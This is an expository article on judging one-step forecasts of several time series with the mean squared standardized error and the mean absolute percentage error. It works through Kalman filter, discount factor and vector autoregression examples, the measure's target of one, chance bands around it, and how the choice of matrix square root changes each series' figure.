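# Mean squared standardized errors and absolute percentage errors in one-step forecasts of several time series

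## One-step forecasts of several series at once

A one-step forecast predicts the next value of a time series from the values observed so far. Statisticians often forecast several related series together, such as the daily prices of several metals, because a movement in one may carry information about the others. To judge the forecasts, they need to scale the errors, since a ten-dollar error may be large for one metal and small for another. The mean squared standardized error (MSSE) scales the one-step errors by the model's forecast uncertainty, squares them, and averages the squares over time. It has one value per entry of the error vector, and its target is one. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages over time the absolute one-step errors as fractions of the observed values. It has one value per series, and lower is better.

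The two measures can disagree. In *Covariance Estimation for Multivariate Conditionally Gaussian Dynamic Linear Models*, Triantafyllopoulos (2008) fitted three models to the London prices of four metals. The model Triantafyllopoulos favoured for its standardized errors had the largest percentage errors on all four metals, even though both measures came from the same forecasts. This can happen because a model produces more than a single guess at each step.

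### The error and the stated uncertainty

Write $y_t$ for the vector of values at time $t$, with one entry per series. Using only data up to time $t-1$, the model produces a point forecast $f_t$ and a forecast covariance $Q_t$. The diagonal of $Q_t$ holds the variances that the model states for its next errors, and the other entries hold the covariances between them. The one-step forecast error is $e_t = y_t - f_t$. With two series, one step might look like this:

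$$f_t=\begin{pmatrix}100\\50\end{pmatrix},\quad Q_t=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad y_t=\begin{pmatrix}103\\49\end{pmatrix},\quad e_t=\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stated standard deviations are 2 and 1, so the first forecast missed by 1.5 standard deviations and the second by 1. The misses are 2.9% and 2.0% of the observed values. The covariance of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, so under the model the two errors were more likely to have the same sign, but they had opposite signs. Dividing each error by its own standard deviation ignores this correlation. The standardized error $u_t$ accounts for it because it is $e_t$ multiplied by an inverse square root of the whole matrix $Q_t$. If the model is right, the entries of $u_t$ have variance one and are uncorrelated.

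### The dynamic linear model and the Kalman cycle

The forecasts in question mostly come from dynamic linear models, which West (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting of Multivariate Time Series*, places at the heart of many applications. Such a model supposes that hidden quantities, together called the state $\theta_t$, evolve linearly over time and generate the observations:

$$y_t = F'\theta_t + v_t,\qquad \theta_t = G\,\theta_{t-1} + w_t.$$

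Here $F$ and $G$ are known matrices, the prime means transposition, and $v_t$ and $w_t$ are independent normal noise with mean zero and covariances $V$ and $W$. The simplest case, which Petris uses as a first example, has one series and one hidden level. The level follows a random walk, and each observation is the level plus noise.

The Kalman filter runs such a model forward one period at a time. It starts each period with a mean $m_{t-1}$ and a covariance $C_{t-1}$ for the state, given everything observed so far. First it predicts. The state's mean moves to $Gm_{t-1}$ and its covariance grows to $R_t = GC_{t-1}G' + W$, and from these follow

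$$f_t = F'Gm_{t-1},\qquad Q_t = F'R_tF + V.$$

The stated uncertainty therefore has two parts, ignorance about the state and noise in the observation. Then $y_t$ arrives, and the filter computes $e_t$. Finally it corrects, moving the state's mean by a multiple of the error and shrinking its covariance:

$$m_t = Gm_{t-1} + A_te_t,\qquad C_t = R_t - A_tQ_tA_t',\qquad A_t = R_tFQ_t^{-1}.$$

For the first series above by itself, the single-level model with $m_{t-1}=100$, $R_t=2$ and $V=2$ gives a forecast of 100 with variance 4. The observation is 103, so the error is 3. The multiplier is $2/4 = 0.5$, so the filter attributes half of the error to the level and half to noise, and raises the level to 101.5 with variance 1.

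The error $e_t$ enters the formula for the mean but not those for $R_t$, $Q_t$ and $C_t$. If $V$ and $W$ are fixed in advance, a single-level model's forecasts could miss by ten standard deviations every day for a year without affecting its forecast variance. In practice $V$ is unknown, and much of Triantafyllopoulos's work is about estimating it from the errors as they arrive. $Q_t$ then depends on this estimate, so large past errors widen later forecast intervals.

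### Discount factors

The covariance $W$, which governs how fast the state can change, is harder still to specify. The usual way round it is a discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1. Write $P_t = GC_{t-1}G'$ for the state's covariance before any new noise. As the lecture notes *Discounting* set it out, the modeller drops $W$ and inflates this covariance directly:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{\delta}P_t,\qquad\text{which implies}\qquad W_t = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}P_t.$$

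At $\delta=1$ there is no inflation, and if $G$ is the identity, the state never changes. Lower values mean faster change, quicker forgetting and wider forecasts. In the example, $R_t=2$ could have come from $C_{t-1}=1.8$ and $\delta=0.9$. If $\delta$ were 0.5 instead, $R_t$ would be 3.6, the forecast variance would rise from 4 to 5.6, and the multiplier would rise from 0.5 to 0.64. The forecast for this step would still be 100 and the error still 3, but the error would be 1.27 standard deviations instead of 1.5. The next forecast would also differ, because the filter would have moved the level to 101.9.

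dos Santos and Parast (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers*, read the discount factor as the proportion of information that survives from one step to the next. A loss of 10% a year then corresponds to about 0.95 for half-yearly data and 0.9997 for daily data. *Discounting* gives 0.9 to 0.99 as the typical range. The metals model with the good standardized errors used 0.35, which on this reading throws away 65% of what the model knows about its state every trading day.

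### Vector autoregressions with fixed and moving coefficients

That metals model was a vector autoregression, which forecasts each series from the recent past of all of them. With $\ell$ lags it has the form

$$y_t = \Phi_1y_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_\ell y_{t-\ell} + \epsilon_t,$$

where each $\Phi_i$ is a square matrix of coefficients and $\epsilon_t$ is noise. For two series and one lag, tomorrow's first value is a multiple of today's first value, plus a multiple of today's second value, plus noise. The number of coefficients grows quickly: four series with two lags already need 32.

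In an ordinary vector autoregression the coefficients are fixed. In a time-varying one, each coefficient follows its own random walk, so the relation between copper today and zinc tomorrow can drift. Triantafyllopoulos writes both as dynamic linear models, with the coefficients as the hidden state and the lagged observations in $F$, which then changes from period to period. Setting $\delta=1$ gives the fixed version and $\delta<1$ the time-varying one. These models remain in use. In *Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Modeling*, Vrotsos and West (2026) count time-varying vector autoregressions among the special cases of a wider class that they apply to macroeconomic series.

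Another variant also lets the noise covariance drift, under a second discount factor $\beta$. Triantafyllopoulos (2008), in *Forecasting with time-varying vector autoregressive models*, tried it on 888 daily returns of IBM shares and the S&P 500 index. Changing $\beta$ alters the stated uncertainty $Q_t$ but not the forecast $f_t$, so in all twelve pairs of runs that differed only in $\beta$, the standardized errors changed while the mean absolute errors were identical.

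### Forecasting in sequence

Every forecast $f_t$ in these exercises uses only data up to $t-1$. Smoothing, which Petris distinguishes from filtering, instead estimates the state at each past date from the whole record. This is useful for studying a series' history, but it would make forecasts look more accurate than they were, since the estimate for Tuesday would already use Tuesday's and Wednesday's prices. Dawid's related prequential principle holds that an assessor should look only at the pairs of forecast and outcome, regardless of how the forecasts were produced. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) adopts this principle, which allows very different models to be compared on the same terms.

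Working in sequence also gives a correct model's errors a useful property: they are uncorrelated over time. If the model is right, $f_t$ is the mean of $y_t$ given the past, so $e_t$ has mean zero whatever the past was. An earlier error $e_s$ is part of that past. Averaging first over $y_t$ with the past held fixed, and then over the past,

$$E(e_te_s') = E\{E(e_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,e_s'\} = 0\qquad (s<t).$$

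A pattern in a model's errors can be used to improve its forecasts. For example, if successive errors in a series had a correlation of 0.5, adding half of the last error to each new forecast would cut the error variance by a quarter.

One-step forecasting is less strict than it looks, because the settings are often chosen using the full record. In the share-price study, Triantafyllopoulos tried 24 combinations of lag length and discount factors and chose the one with the highest likelihood on those same 888 days. Each forecast used only earlier data, but its settings depended on later data too. West warns that models that score well one step ahead may forecast poorly at longer horizons or be poor guides to the decisions that depend on the forecasts.

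### Calibration and sharpness

A point forecast is a single value for each series, while a forecast distribution assigns probabilities to all the values that might occur. When the noise covariances are known, a dynamic linear model gives a normal forecast distribution with mean $f_t$ and covariance $Q_t$, and $f_t$ is used as the point forecast. The mean is a sensible choice because it minimizes the expected squared error, though other penalties for error can favour other points. The MSSE uses both $f_t$ and $Q_t$, while the MAPE uses only $f_t$.

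Calibration and sharpness are distinct properties of a forecast distribution. Calibration is how well the predicted uncertainty matches the actual errors, so checking it requires the outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the predicted uncertainty is, so we can measure it before any outcomes are known.

Gneiting and colleagues show with a simulation that calibrated forecasts can differ in accuracy. In each of 10,000 periods they draw $\mu_t$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then draw the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance 1. One forecaster sees $\mu_t$ and states that second distribution. Another, whom they call climatological, ignores $\mu_t$ and always states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes. Both forecasters pass a standard check of calibration, which is whether the outcomes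 fall evenly across the percentiles of the stated distributions. The climatological forecaster's errors are also uncorrelated over time. Yet the first forecaster states half the variance and has half the mean squared error. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that one should prefer the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. Calibration has to come first because one can make any model sharp by shrinking $Q_t$.

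### The no-change forecast

Before crediting a model with skill, it helps to compare its errors with those of the no-change forecast, $f_t = y_{t-1}$, which needs no model and repeats the last value. In the two-series example, suppose the previous values were 102 and 50. The no-change errors are then 1 and −1, or 1.0% and 2.0% of the observed values, against 2.9% and 2.0% for the model. One period is too little evidence to judge the model, but the no-change forecast is a serious benchmark for prices. If a series is a pure random walk, its last value is the mean of the next one given the past, and no other forecast has a smaller expected squared error.

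The no-change rule is also a special or limiting case of the models it is compared with. A vector autoregression with one lag reproduces it when $\Phi_1$ is the identity matrix. The single-level model approaches it as $\delta$ falls towards zero, because the multiplier then tends to one and the estimated level approaches the latest observation. A vector autoregression that forecasts worse than no change would therefore have done better with the identity matrix than with its estimated coefficients.

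The no-change rule gives only a point forecast, so its MAPE can be computed directly, but its MSSE also requires a covariance, which could be estimated, for example, from past one-step changes. The metals comparison did not include the no-change rule itself. The closest of its three models forecasts the last price plus a slowly changing drift, and it had the lowest percentage errors.

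## The mean squared standardized error and why its target is one

The forecast covariance $Q_t$ enters the MSSE through the standardized error,

$$u_t = Q_t^{-1/2}e_t,$$

where $Q_t^{-1/2}$ is any matrix that satisfies $Q_t^{-1/2}\,Q_t\,(Q_t^{-1/2})' = I$. More than one matrix does, and the choice affects the individual entries of $u_t$. The examples below use the symmetric one, as Triantafyllopoulos did for the metals. With $p$ series and $N$ forecasts, the MSSE is the vector

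$$\text{MSSE}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\begin{pmatrix}u_{1t}^2\\ \vdots\\ u_{pt}^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a single series, this is the average of $e_t^2/Q_t$.

In the two-series example, the errors were 3 and −1, and the stated variances were 4 and 1 with a covariance of 1. The calculation for that one period is

$$u_t\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.54&-0.20\\-0.20&1.14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\-1\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.83\\-1.73\end{pmatrix},$$

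so the period contributes squares of 3.33 and 3.00. Dividing each error by its own standard deviation, which ignores the correlation, would have given only 2.25 and 1.

### Deriving the target

Suppose the model is right, so that, given the past, $e_t$ has mean zero and covariance $Q_t$. The model computes $Q_t$ from past data, so it is a constant once we hold the past fixed, and its root can come outside the expectation:

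$$E(u_tu_t'\mid \text{past}) = Q_t^{-1/2}\,E(e_te_t'\mid\text{past})\,(Q_t^{-1/2})' = Q_t^{-1/2}\,Q_t\,(Q_t^{-1/2})' = I.$$

The diagonal of this matrix gives $E(u_{it}^2\mid\text{past})=1$ for every entry. This holds for any past, so the unconditional expectation is also one. The average of $N$ such squares therefore has expectation one, which is the target. The derivation uses only the mean and covariance of the error, so it does not require normal errors or independence between periods.

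For one series with stated variance $q$, actual error variance $v$ and average error $b$, the expected MSSE is $(v+b^2)/q$, so a biased forecast raises it. Bias does not change the variance of the standardized errors around their own mean. For machine-learning predictions, *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) uses the variance of the standardized errors when the errors are unbiased, and their mean square, again with a target of one, when the stated uncertainty is supposed to cover bias as well.

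### Reading values above and below one

A value above one means the errors were larger than the model's forecast uncertainty implied, and a value below one means they were smaller. If the true error covariance is $c$ times $Q_t$, the expected value of every entry is $c$. An MSSE of 4 therefore corresponds to errors twice as large as the forecast standard deviations, and 0.25 to errors half as large.

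The share-price study has examples of both. With one lag, $\delta=0.98$ and $\beta=0.99$, Triantafyllopoulos obtained values of 2.408 and 2.046, so the stated standard deviations were only about two thirds of the typical size of the errors. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.9 increased the stated standard deviations and brought the values to 0.979 and 0.949. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.8 as well reduced them to 0.044 and 0.026, so the errors were typically only about a fifth and a sixth of the stated standard deviations.

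The MSSE's distance from one can mislead, because the MSSE cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. Stating half the right standard deviation gives an MSSE of 4, which is 3 above the target, while stating double gives 0.25, which is only 0.75 below. *Time Dependence in Kalman Filter Tuning* (2021) avoids this asymmetry by taking the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of the observed average to its target, which is 1.39 in both cases.

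A simpler check compares the mean squared error with the mean stated variance. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out that this ignores which uncertainty belongs to which error, and that averaging the squared ratios of error to uncertainty is stricter. Suppose a model states a variance of 1 on half the days and 9 on the other half, while the true error variance is always 5. The expected mean squared error and the mean stated variance are then both 5, so the model passes the simpler check, but its expected MSSE is $(5/1+5/9)/2\approx2.8$ instead of 1.

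### Origin in Kalman filter residuals

The MSSE summarizes a much older diagnostic based on the Kalman filter's one-step errors, often called innovations. Harvey and Koopman (1992), in *Diagnostic checking of unobserved-components time series models*, describe innovations as the usual material for checking such models. According to Estima's software documentation, the standardized innovations should be uncorrelated and normal, with mean zero and variance one, under the model's assumptions. The MSSE combines the mean and variance requirements into one number per entry. Triantafyllopoulos (2006), in *Multivariate Control Charts based on Bayesian State Space Models*, used it with the MAPE to check a model's adequacy and credited the statistician Chatfield for the discussion of both.

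Engineers who use the Kalman filter for tracking usually compute a single figure for all the entries, the squared Mahalanobis distance $e_t'Q_t^{-1}e_t$, which they call the normalized innovation squared. It equals the sum of the squared entries of $u_t$, so its expected value is $p$. If the errors are also normal, it has a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom (*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, 2023). The same paper points out that the measure is practical because it requires only the observations, whereas the corresponding check on the hidden state requires the true state, which is usually available only in simulation. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a filter pessimistic when its average falls below the chi-square bounds and optimistic when the average lies above them.

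The target of one applies when every forecast error is included in the average. Tracking systems often use a gate to reject observations too far from the forecast, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual target then no longer applies to the observations that remain. For one series with normal errors, discarding errors beyond two standard deviations lowers the expected mean square from 1 to 0.77, even though the filter is correct. Deleting outliers before computing an MSSE lowers its target in the same way.

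### When the covariance is unknown

In practice the modeller has to estimate the noise covariance, and this can move the target. Take one series whose errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and suppose the modeller replaces $\sigma^2$ by $s^2$, the average of $k$ earlier squared errors. The new error is independent of $s^2$, and $ks^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-square distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, whose reciprocal has mean $1/(k-2)$. Therefore

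$$E\!\left(\frac{e_t^2}{s^2}\right)=\sigma^2E\!\left(\frac{1}{s^2}\right)=\frac{k}{k-2}\qquad(k>2).$$

The estimate $s^2$ is right on average, but the squared ratio $e_t^2/s^2$ still averages more than one, because underestimates of the variance raise it more than overestimates lower it. The unsquared ratio $e_t/s$ follows a Student t distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal.

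A Bayesian model of several series arrives at a similar result by averaging the normal forecast distribution over the covariance matrices that remain plausible. With the standard choice of prior, an inverted Wishart distribution, the result is a multivariate Student t. In the usual parametrization, with scale matrix $H_t$, its density is proportional to

$$\left(1+\tfrac1k\,e_t'H_t^{-1}e_t\right)^{-(k+p)/2},\qquad\text{and its covariance is}\qquad Q_t=\frac{k}{k-2}H_t.$$

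The scale matrix is thus smaller than the covariance. If the analyst standardizes with $H_t$ by mistake, the target becomes $k/(k-2)$ instead of 1. In the share-price study, $k$ equals $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so $\beta=0.9$ gives 9 degrees of freedom and a target of $9/7\approx1.29$. At $\beta=0.99$, $k$ is 99 and the target is about 1.02.

Triantafyllopoulos's papers also use another parametrization, in which the scale matrix absorbs the factor $k$. The density is then proportional to $(1+e_t'H_t^{-1}e_t)^{-(k+p)/2}$ and the covariance is $H_t/(k-2)$. *Multivariate Stochastic Volatility with Bayesian Dynamic Linear Models* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2008) therefore includes a factor of $k-2$ inside the square root that standardizes the errors, which restores the target of one. Without that factor, the target would be $1/(k-2)$, or 0.14 for $k=9$. Applying the usual correction of $k/(k-2)$ to this scale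 matrix would make the covariance $k$ times too large and the expected MSSE $1/k$, or 0.11.

The share-price paper defines the standardized error in two ways, one using the scale matrix and one using the covariance, and computes the MSSE from the covariance version. Its covariance formula follows the convention with $H_t/(k-2)$, but its formula for comparing two models by the densities they gave the observations has the form of the usual convention. Anyone recomputing the results should therefore check which scale matrix each formula requires.

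In either convention, the covariance exists only for $k>2$. With a single discount factor, this means $\beta>2/3$. With a separate factor for each series, the average of the factors must exceed 2/3. Otherwise, the errors can't be standardized by their covariance, and the MSSE has no target.

### How far chance can move the value

A correct model rarely scores exactly one. If the errors are normal given the past, each $u_{it}$ is standard normal, with $E(u_{it}^4)=3$, so $u_{it}^2$ has variance $3-1=2$. The average of $N$ such squares has variance $2/N$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$. The metals study covered 210 trading days, which gives a standard deviation of 0.098, and about 95% of values should fall within

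$$1\pm1.96\sqrt{2/210}\approx 0.81\text{ to }1.19.$$

The exact chi-square calculation gives almost the same band, 0.82 to 1.20. If the model is correct and the errors are normal, each entry has a 5% chance of falling outside the band, so with four series the chance that at least one entry does is about 19%.

Student t errors widen the band. After standardization by the covariance, the fourth moment is $3(k-2)/(k-4)$, so the variance of a square is

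$$\frac{3(k-2)}{k-4}-1=\frac{2k-2}{k-4}\qquad(k>4),$$

which replaces the 2 in the normal formula. For $k=9$ it is 3.2, and the band for 210 forecasts becomes 0.76 to 1.24. For the 888 share returns it is about 0.88 to 1.12. The model that Triantafyllopoulos chose there, with two lags, scored 0.991 and 0.975, well inside. The same settings with three lags gave 0.859 and 0.866, slightly too low to put down to chance.

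At $k\le4$ the variance of the squares is infinite, so this formula gives no band. The average still approaches one as $N$ grows, but a few extreme days can dominate it even in a long record. The volatility study by Triantafyllopoulos, which used 333 daily returns on the same four metals, is an example. Its preferred model has discount factors of 0.66 for two metals and 0.9 for the other two, which average 0.78 and give $k\approx3.5$. The MSSE values were 1.05, 1.37, 1.34 and 0.94. The model would fail on copper and lead under the normal band for 333 forecasts, 0.85 to 1.15, but that band does not apply under the model's own assumptions.

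When the shape of the error distribution is unknown, the analyst can estimate the band from the data. *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) warns that the chi-square test is not robust to non-normal errors, and uses a bootstrap interval instead. A basic bootstrap resamples the observed standardized errors many times with replacement and records how much the statistic varies between samples. This does not solve the problem of very heavy tails, because the ordinary bootstrap for a mean also fails when the variance is infinite.

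The formula $2/N$ adds up the variances of the squares, which requires the squares to be uncorrelated over time, but not independent. If the model has the right mean and covariance at each step, $u_{it}^2-1$ has mean zero whatever the past was. The squares are therefore uncorrelated over time, as the errors themselves are, provided that the squares have finite variance. This holds even if the shape of the error distribution changes from day to day in a way that depends on earlier data, but the 2 in the formula is then replaced by the average variance of the squares.

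Uncorrelated errors alone would not be enough, because their squares can still be substantially correlated over time. This can happen when a model misses bursts of volatility, since large errors of either sign then come in clusters. For a long record, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average of the squares by roughly $1+2(\rho_1+\rho_2+\dots)$, where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between squares $j$ periods apart. If these correlations start at 0.5 and halve with each further period, the variance triples, and the half-width of the normal band for 210 days grows from 0.19 to 0.33.

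### Known and estimated covariances in a simulation

Triantafyllopoulos used simulations to test how much difference estimating the covariance makes when the rest of the model is right. The simulations generated 1,000 pairs of series, each 500 periods long, from each of three kinds of model: a wandering level, a level with a changing trend, and a seasonal pattern. Each kind was combined with three noise covariances, whose correlations were about 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99. The filter ran once with the true noise covariance and once with an estimate that it updated as data arrived. The table gives the two MSSE entries, averaged over the 1,000 pairs.

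| Model | Noise variances | Covariance known | Covariance estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 and 5 | 0.999, 0.995 | 0.994, 1.071 |
| Level | 100 and 80 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.939, 0.914 |
| Level | 1 and 50 | 0.998, 0.997 | 0.773, 1.026 |
| Trend | 2 and 5 | 0.992, 0.996 | 0.875, 1.141 |
| Trend | 100 and 80 | 1.002, 0.997 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| Trend | 1 and 50 | 1.000, 0.996 | 0.774, 1.031 |
| Seasonal | 2 and 5 | 0.997, 0.999 | 0.930, 1.092 |
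| Seasonal | 100 and 80 | 0.998, 0.996 | 0.903, 0.864 |
| Seasonal | 1 and 50 | 0.998, 0.996 | 0.805, 1.026 |

When the covariance is known, every entry is within 0.01 of one, consistent with the derivation. Each entry averages 500,000 squared standardized errors, so chance variation gives it a standard deviation of only about 0.002. Sixteen of the 18 entries are slightly below one, possibly because the filter had a vague starting point, with an initial state variance of 1,000. If the series began near the assumed starting value, the first standardized errors would be almost zero, and each period with such errors would lower the average by 0.002.

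With the covariance estimated, the entries range from 0.77 to 1.14. These gaps are far too large to be chance. They are also surprising at first sight, because the estimator works against them. For a single series, Triantafyllopoulos's update of the noise variance estimate $s_t$ reduces to

$$s_t=s_{t-1}\left(1+\frac{u_t^2-1}{n_0+t}\right),$$

where $n_0$ is the weight on the starting estimate. The estimate rises when the squared standardized error exceeds one and falls when it is below one. But each new error counts for less than the one before. At $n_0+t=100$, an error of two standard deviations raises the estimate by only 3%.

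The starting estimates also assumed no correlation between the two series, although the true correlations were very high. In the level model with variances of 1 and 50, the estimated correlation averaged 0.78 over the 500 periods and was still only 0.91 at the end, against a true value of 0.99. When two noises are almost perfectly correlated, the part of one that cannot be predicted from the other is very small. Underestimating the correlation overstates that part, which helps explain the low entry of 0.773.

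Triantafyllopoulos takes the table as evidence that the estimator is accurate, but notes the low values under the third covariance. That seems fair for the level model with variances of 2 and 5, but less so for the table as a whole. For one series of 500 periods with normal errors, the 95% band is 0.88 to 1.12, and six of the 18 averages lie outside it. An analyst could therefore reject a model with the right structure because its covariance estimate had not settled. Estimation was harder in the metals study, which had only 210 days of data for ten distinct variances and covariances.

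A separate run on a single pair of series shows how long the variance estimate can take to settle. The true noise variance was 2, and the estimate was 1.24 after 100 observations and 1.85 after 500. A slower simulation method that used all the data up to each of those points gave 1.68 and 2.11.

### Two other measures with similar names

Forecasters also use MSSE to mean mean squared *scaled* error, which divides by the error of a naive forecast instead of the model's stated uncertainty. With training data up to time $T$ and $J$ later test observations, it is

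$$\frac{\frac1J\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+J}(y_t-f_t)^2}{\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}.$$

The *mean squared scaled error* divides a forecast's mean squared error by that of the no-change forecast on the training data. The aeon documentation abbreviates this ratio as MSSE and its square root as RMSSE, but Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021), in *NeuralProphet*, at one point use MSSE for the square root. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) introduced scaled errors in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, and forecasters often use them instead of percentage errors. The M5 forecasting competition used the RMSSE, according to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), and *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) applies it to car sales.

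In one-step forecasting, a value below one on this measure means a smaller error than that of the no-change forecast on the training data, and lower is always better. A model that scores 0.5 has done well, whereas a mean squared standardized error of 0.5 means that the stated variances were about twice as large as they should have been.

The mean squared standardized error can also be confused with squared error on normalized data. Many machine-learning studies subtract each series' historical mean, divide by its historical standard deviation, and report an ordinary mean squared error on the result. *Dish-TS* (2023) names two influential 2021 papers that evaluate forecasts this way, but itself returns to the original data. This normalization does not use the model's own uncertainty, and a score of one is poor. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024) notes that an error normalized by the variance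 of the target series equals one when every forecast is that series' mean.

Suppose a price follows a random walk whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 1, and the price level had a standard deviation of 10 over the training period. A forecaster predicts no change and states a variance of either 1, which is correct, or 4. The expected scores are roughly as follows.

| Measure | Divisor for the squared error | Score if stated variance is 1 | Score if stated variance is 4 | Best value |
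|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared standardized error | Variance the model states for that forecast | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean squared scaled error | Naive forecast's mean squared error in training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error on normalized data | Variance of the series in training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Only the standardized measure changes when the stated uncertainty changes. The score of 0.01 also looks impressive for a forecast that repeats yesterday's price. *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023) warns that errors on normalized data can look deceptively low in this way, and recommends converting forecasts back to the original units and adding percentage measures.

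## How the matrix square root changes the figure for each series

The choice of inverse square root affects which series appears to be badly forecast when the model is wrong. Under a correct model, the MSSE averages one whichever root is used.

Take two series with stated variances of 1 and a stated correlation of 0.8, and suppose that in one period the errors are 1 and −1:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad e=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

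Each error is as large as its stated standard deviation, so standardizing the two separately gives squares of (1, 1), which look ordinary. But the pair is unusual, because errors with a correlation of 0.8 should usually be close together. Their difference has a stated variance of $1+1-2(0.8)=0.4$, or a standard deviation of 0.63, and the actual difference is 2, more than three times that standard deviation.

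### The sum is the same for every root

Write $W$ for the inverse square root. The condition $WQW'=I$ implies $W'W=Q^{-1}$, so the squared entries of $u=We$ add up to

$$u'u=e'W'We=e'Q^{-1}e,$$

the squared Mahalanobis distance, and $W$ has dropped out. In the example the sum is $(1+1+1.6)/0.36=10$, against an expected value of 2.

The choice of root affects only how this total is divided between the entries. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that infinitely many matrices satisfy the condition and that they differ by a rotation. For a single period with two series, choosing a suitable rotation can give any division of the 10, from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

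### The Cholesky root depends on the order of the series

The Cholesky root starts from the lower triangular matrix $L$ with positive diagonal entries and $LL'=Q$. The standardized error is then $L^{-1}e$:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=L^{-1}e=\begin{pmatrix}1\\(-1-0.8)/0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squares are (1, 9). The first entry measures the error in the first series on its own, and the second measures the error in the second series given the first. When the first error is 1, the model implies a second error with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. The actual second error of −1 is three standard deviations below that mean, which gives the squared value of 9. With more series, each entry measures the error in one series given the errors in all those before it.

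Putting the second series first swaps the squares, so the second series now has 1 and the first has 9. The forecasts and data are the same, but an analyst who judges each series by its entry would now blame the first series instead of the second.

A report needs to state which matrix the software factors as well as the order of the series, because programs can factor different matrices. Kessy and colleagues factor $Q^{-1}$ instead of $Q$, so the last standardized error depends only on the last series, and the result is (9, 1) with the series in their original order. If $Q^{-1}=MM'$ with $M$ lower triangular, the correct standardized error is $M'e$. It is easy to use $Me$ by mistake, which gives squares that add up to 8.2 in the example. Comparing the sum with $e'Q^{-1}e$ helps detect this mistake.

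A Cholesky root makes most sense when the series have a natural order, for instance when they come from markets that close one after another during the day. Four metals traded on the same exchange have no such order.

### The symmetric root depends on the units

The symmetric root treats the two series alike:

$$Q^{-1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.49&-0.75\\-0.75&1.49\end{pmatrix},\qquad u\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.24\\-2.24\end{pmatrix},$$

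with squares of (5, 5). Reordering the series only reorders the entries. The price is that each entry is now a mixture. The first is 1.49 times the first error minus 0.75 times the second, so a bad forecast of either series can raise both entries.

The symmetric root also has a less obvious problem. Suppose we measure the first series in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres. Its numbers grow tenfold, and the same forecasts and outcomes give

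$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}100&8\\8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad e=\begin{pmatrix}10\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric root now gives squares of about (1.50, 8.50) instead of (5, 5). The Cholesky squares stay at (1, 9) because each series' error and its conditional standard deviation grow by the same factor.

This happens because the symmetric root, as Kessy and colleagues prove, keeps the standardized vector as close to the original as any valid root can, in expected squared distance. That distance is in the original units, so the series with the larger numbers dominates it. As the first series' units shrink, the symmetric squares approach (1, 9), the Cholesky result with the first series first, and as the units grow, the squares approach (9, 1). With very unequal variances, the symmetric root therefore behaves like a Cholesky root that puts the series with the larger variance first.

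If the series are prices, quoting copper per kilogram instead of per tonne would change the entries of a symmetric MSSE, even if the forecasts were equivalent. Log returns avoid this problem because a change of units cancels out, but a more volatile series still gets more weight.

### A root that depends on neither

The remedy is to divide each error by its stated standard deviation first, and only then remove the correlation with a symmetric root. With $D$ for the diagonal matrix of stated standard deviations and $P$ for the stated correlation matrix,

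$$u=P^{-1/2}D^{-1}e.$$

The first step removes the units, and the second does not depend on order. The example gives (5, 5) in either set of units.

| Standardization | Squares, original units | Squares, first series in smaller units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each error by its own standard deviation | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Cholesky root of $Q$, first series first | 1, 9 | 1, 9 | 10 |
| Cholesky root of $Q$, second series first | 9, 1 | 9, 1 | 10 |
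| Symmetric root of the covariance matrix | 5, 5 | 1.50, 8.50 | 10 |
| Symmetric root of the correlation matrix | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 |

Kessy and colleagues call this method ZCA-cor and recommend it when the standardized variables should stay as similar as possible to the original ones. They show that it maximizes the sum of the correlations between each standardized variable and its original. For the four measurements in the classic iris flower data set, those correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. With their Cholesky root, one variable had a correlation of 1 and another had a correlation of only 0.27, so the entry labeled with the second variable's name was only weakly related to that variable.

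The correlation-based root removes two arbitrary influences on the figures, but each entry still mixes errors from more than one series. In the example, each entry has a correlation of 0.89 with its own series' error and 0.45 with the other's.

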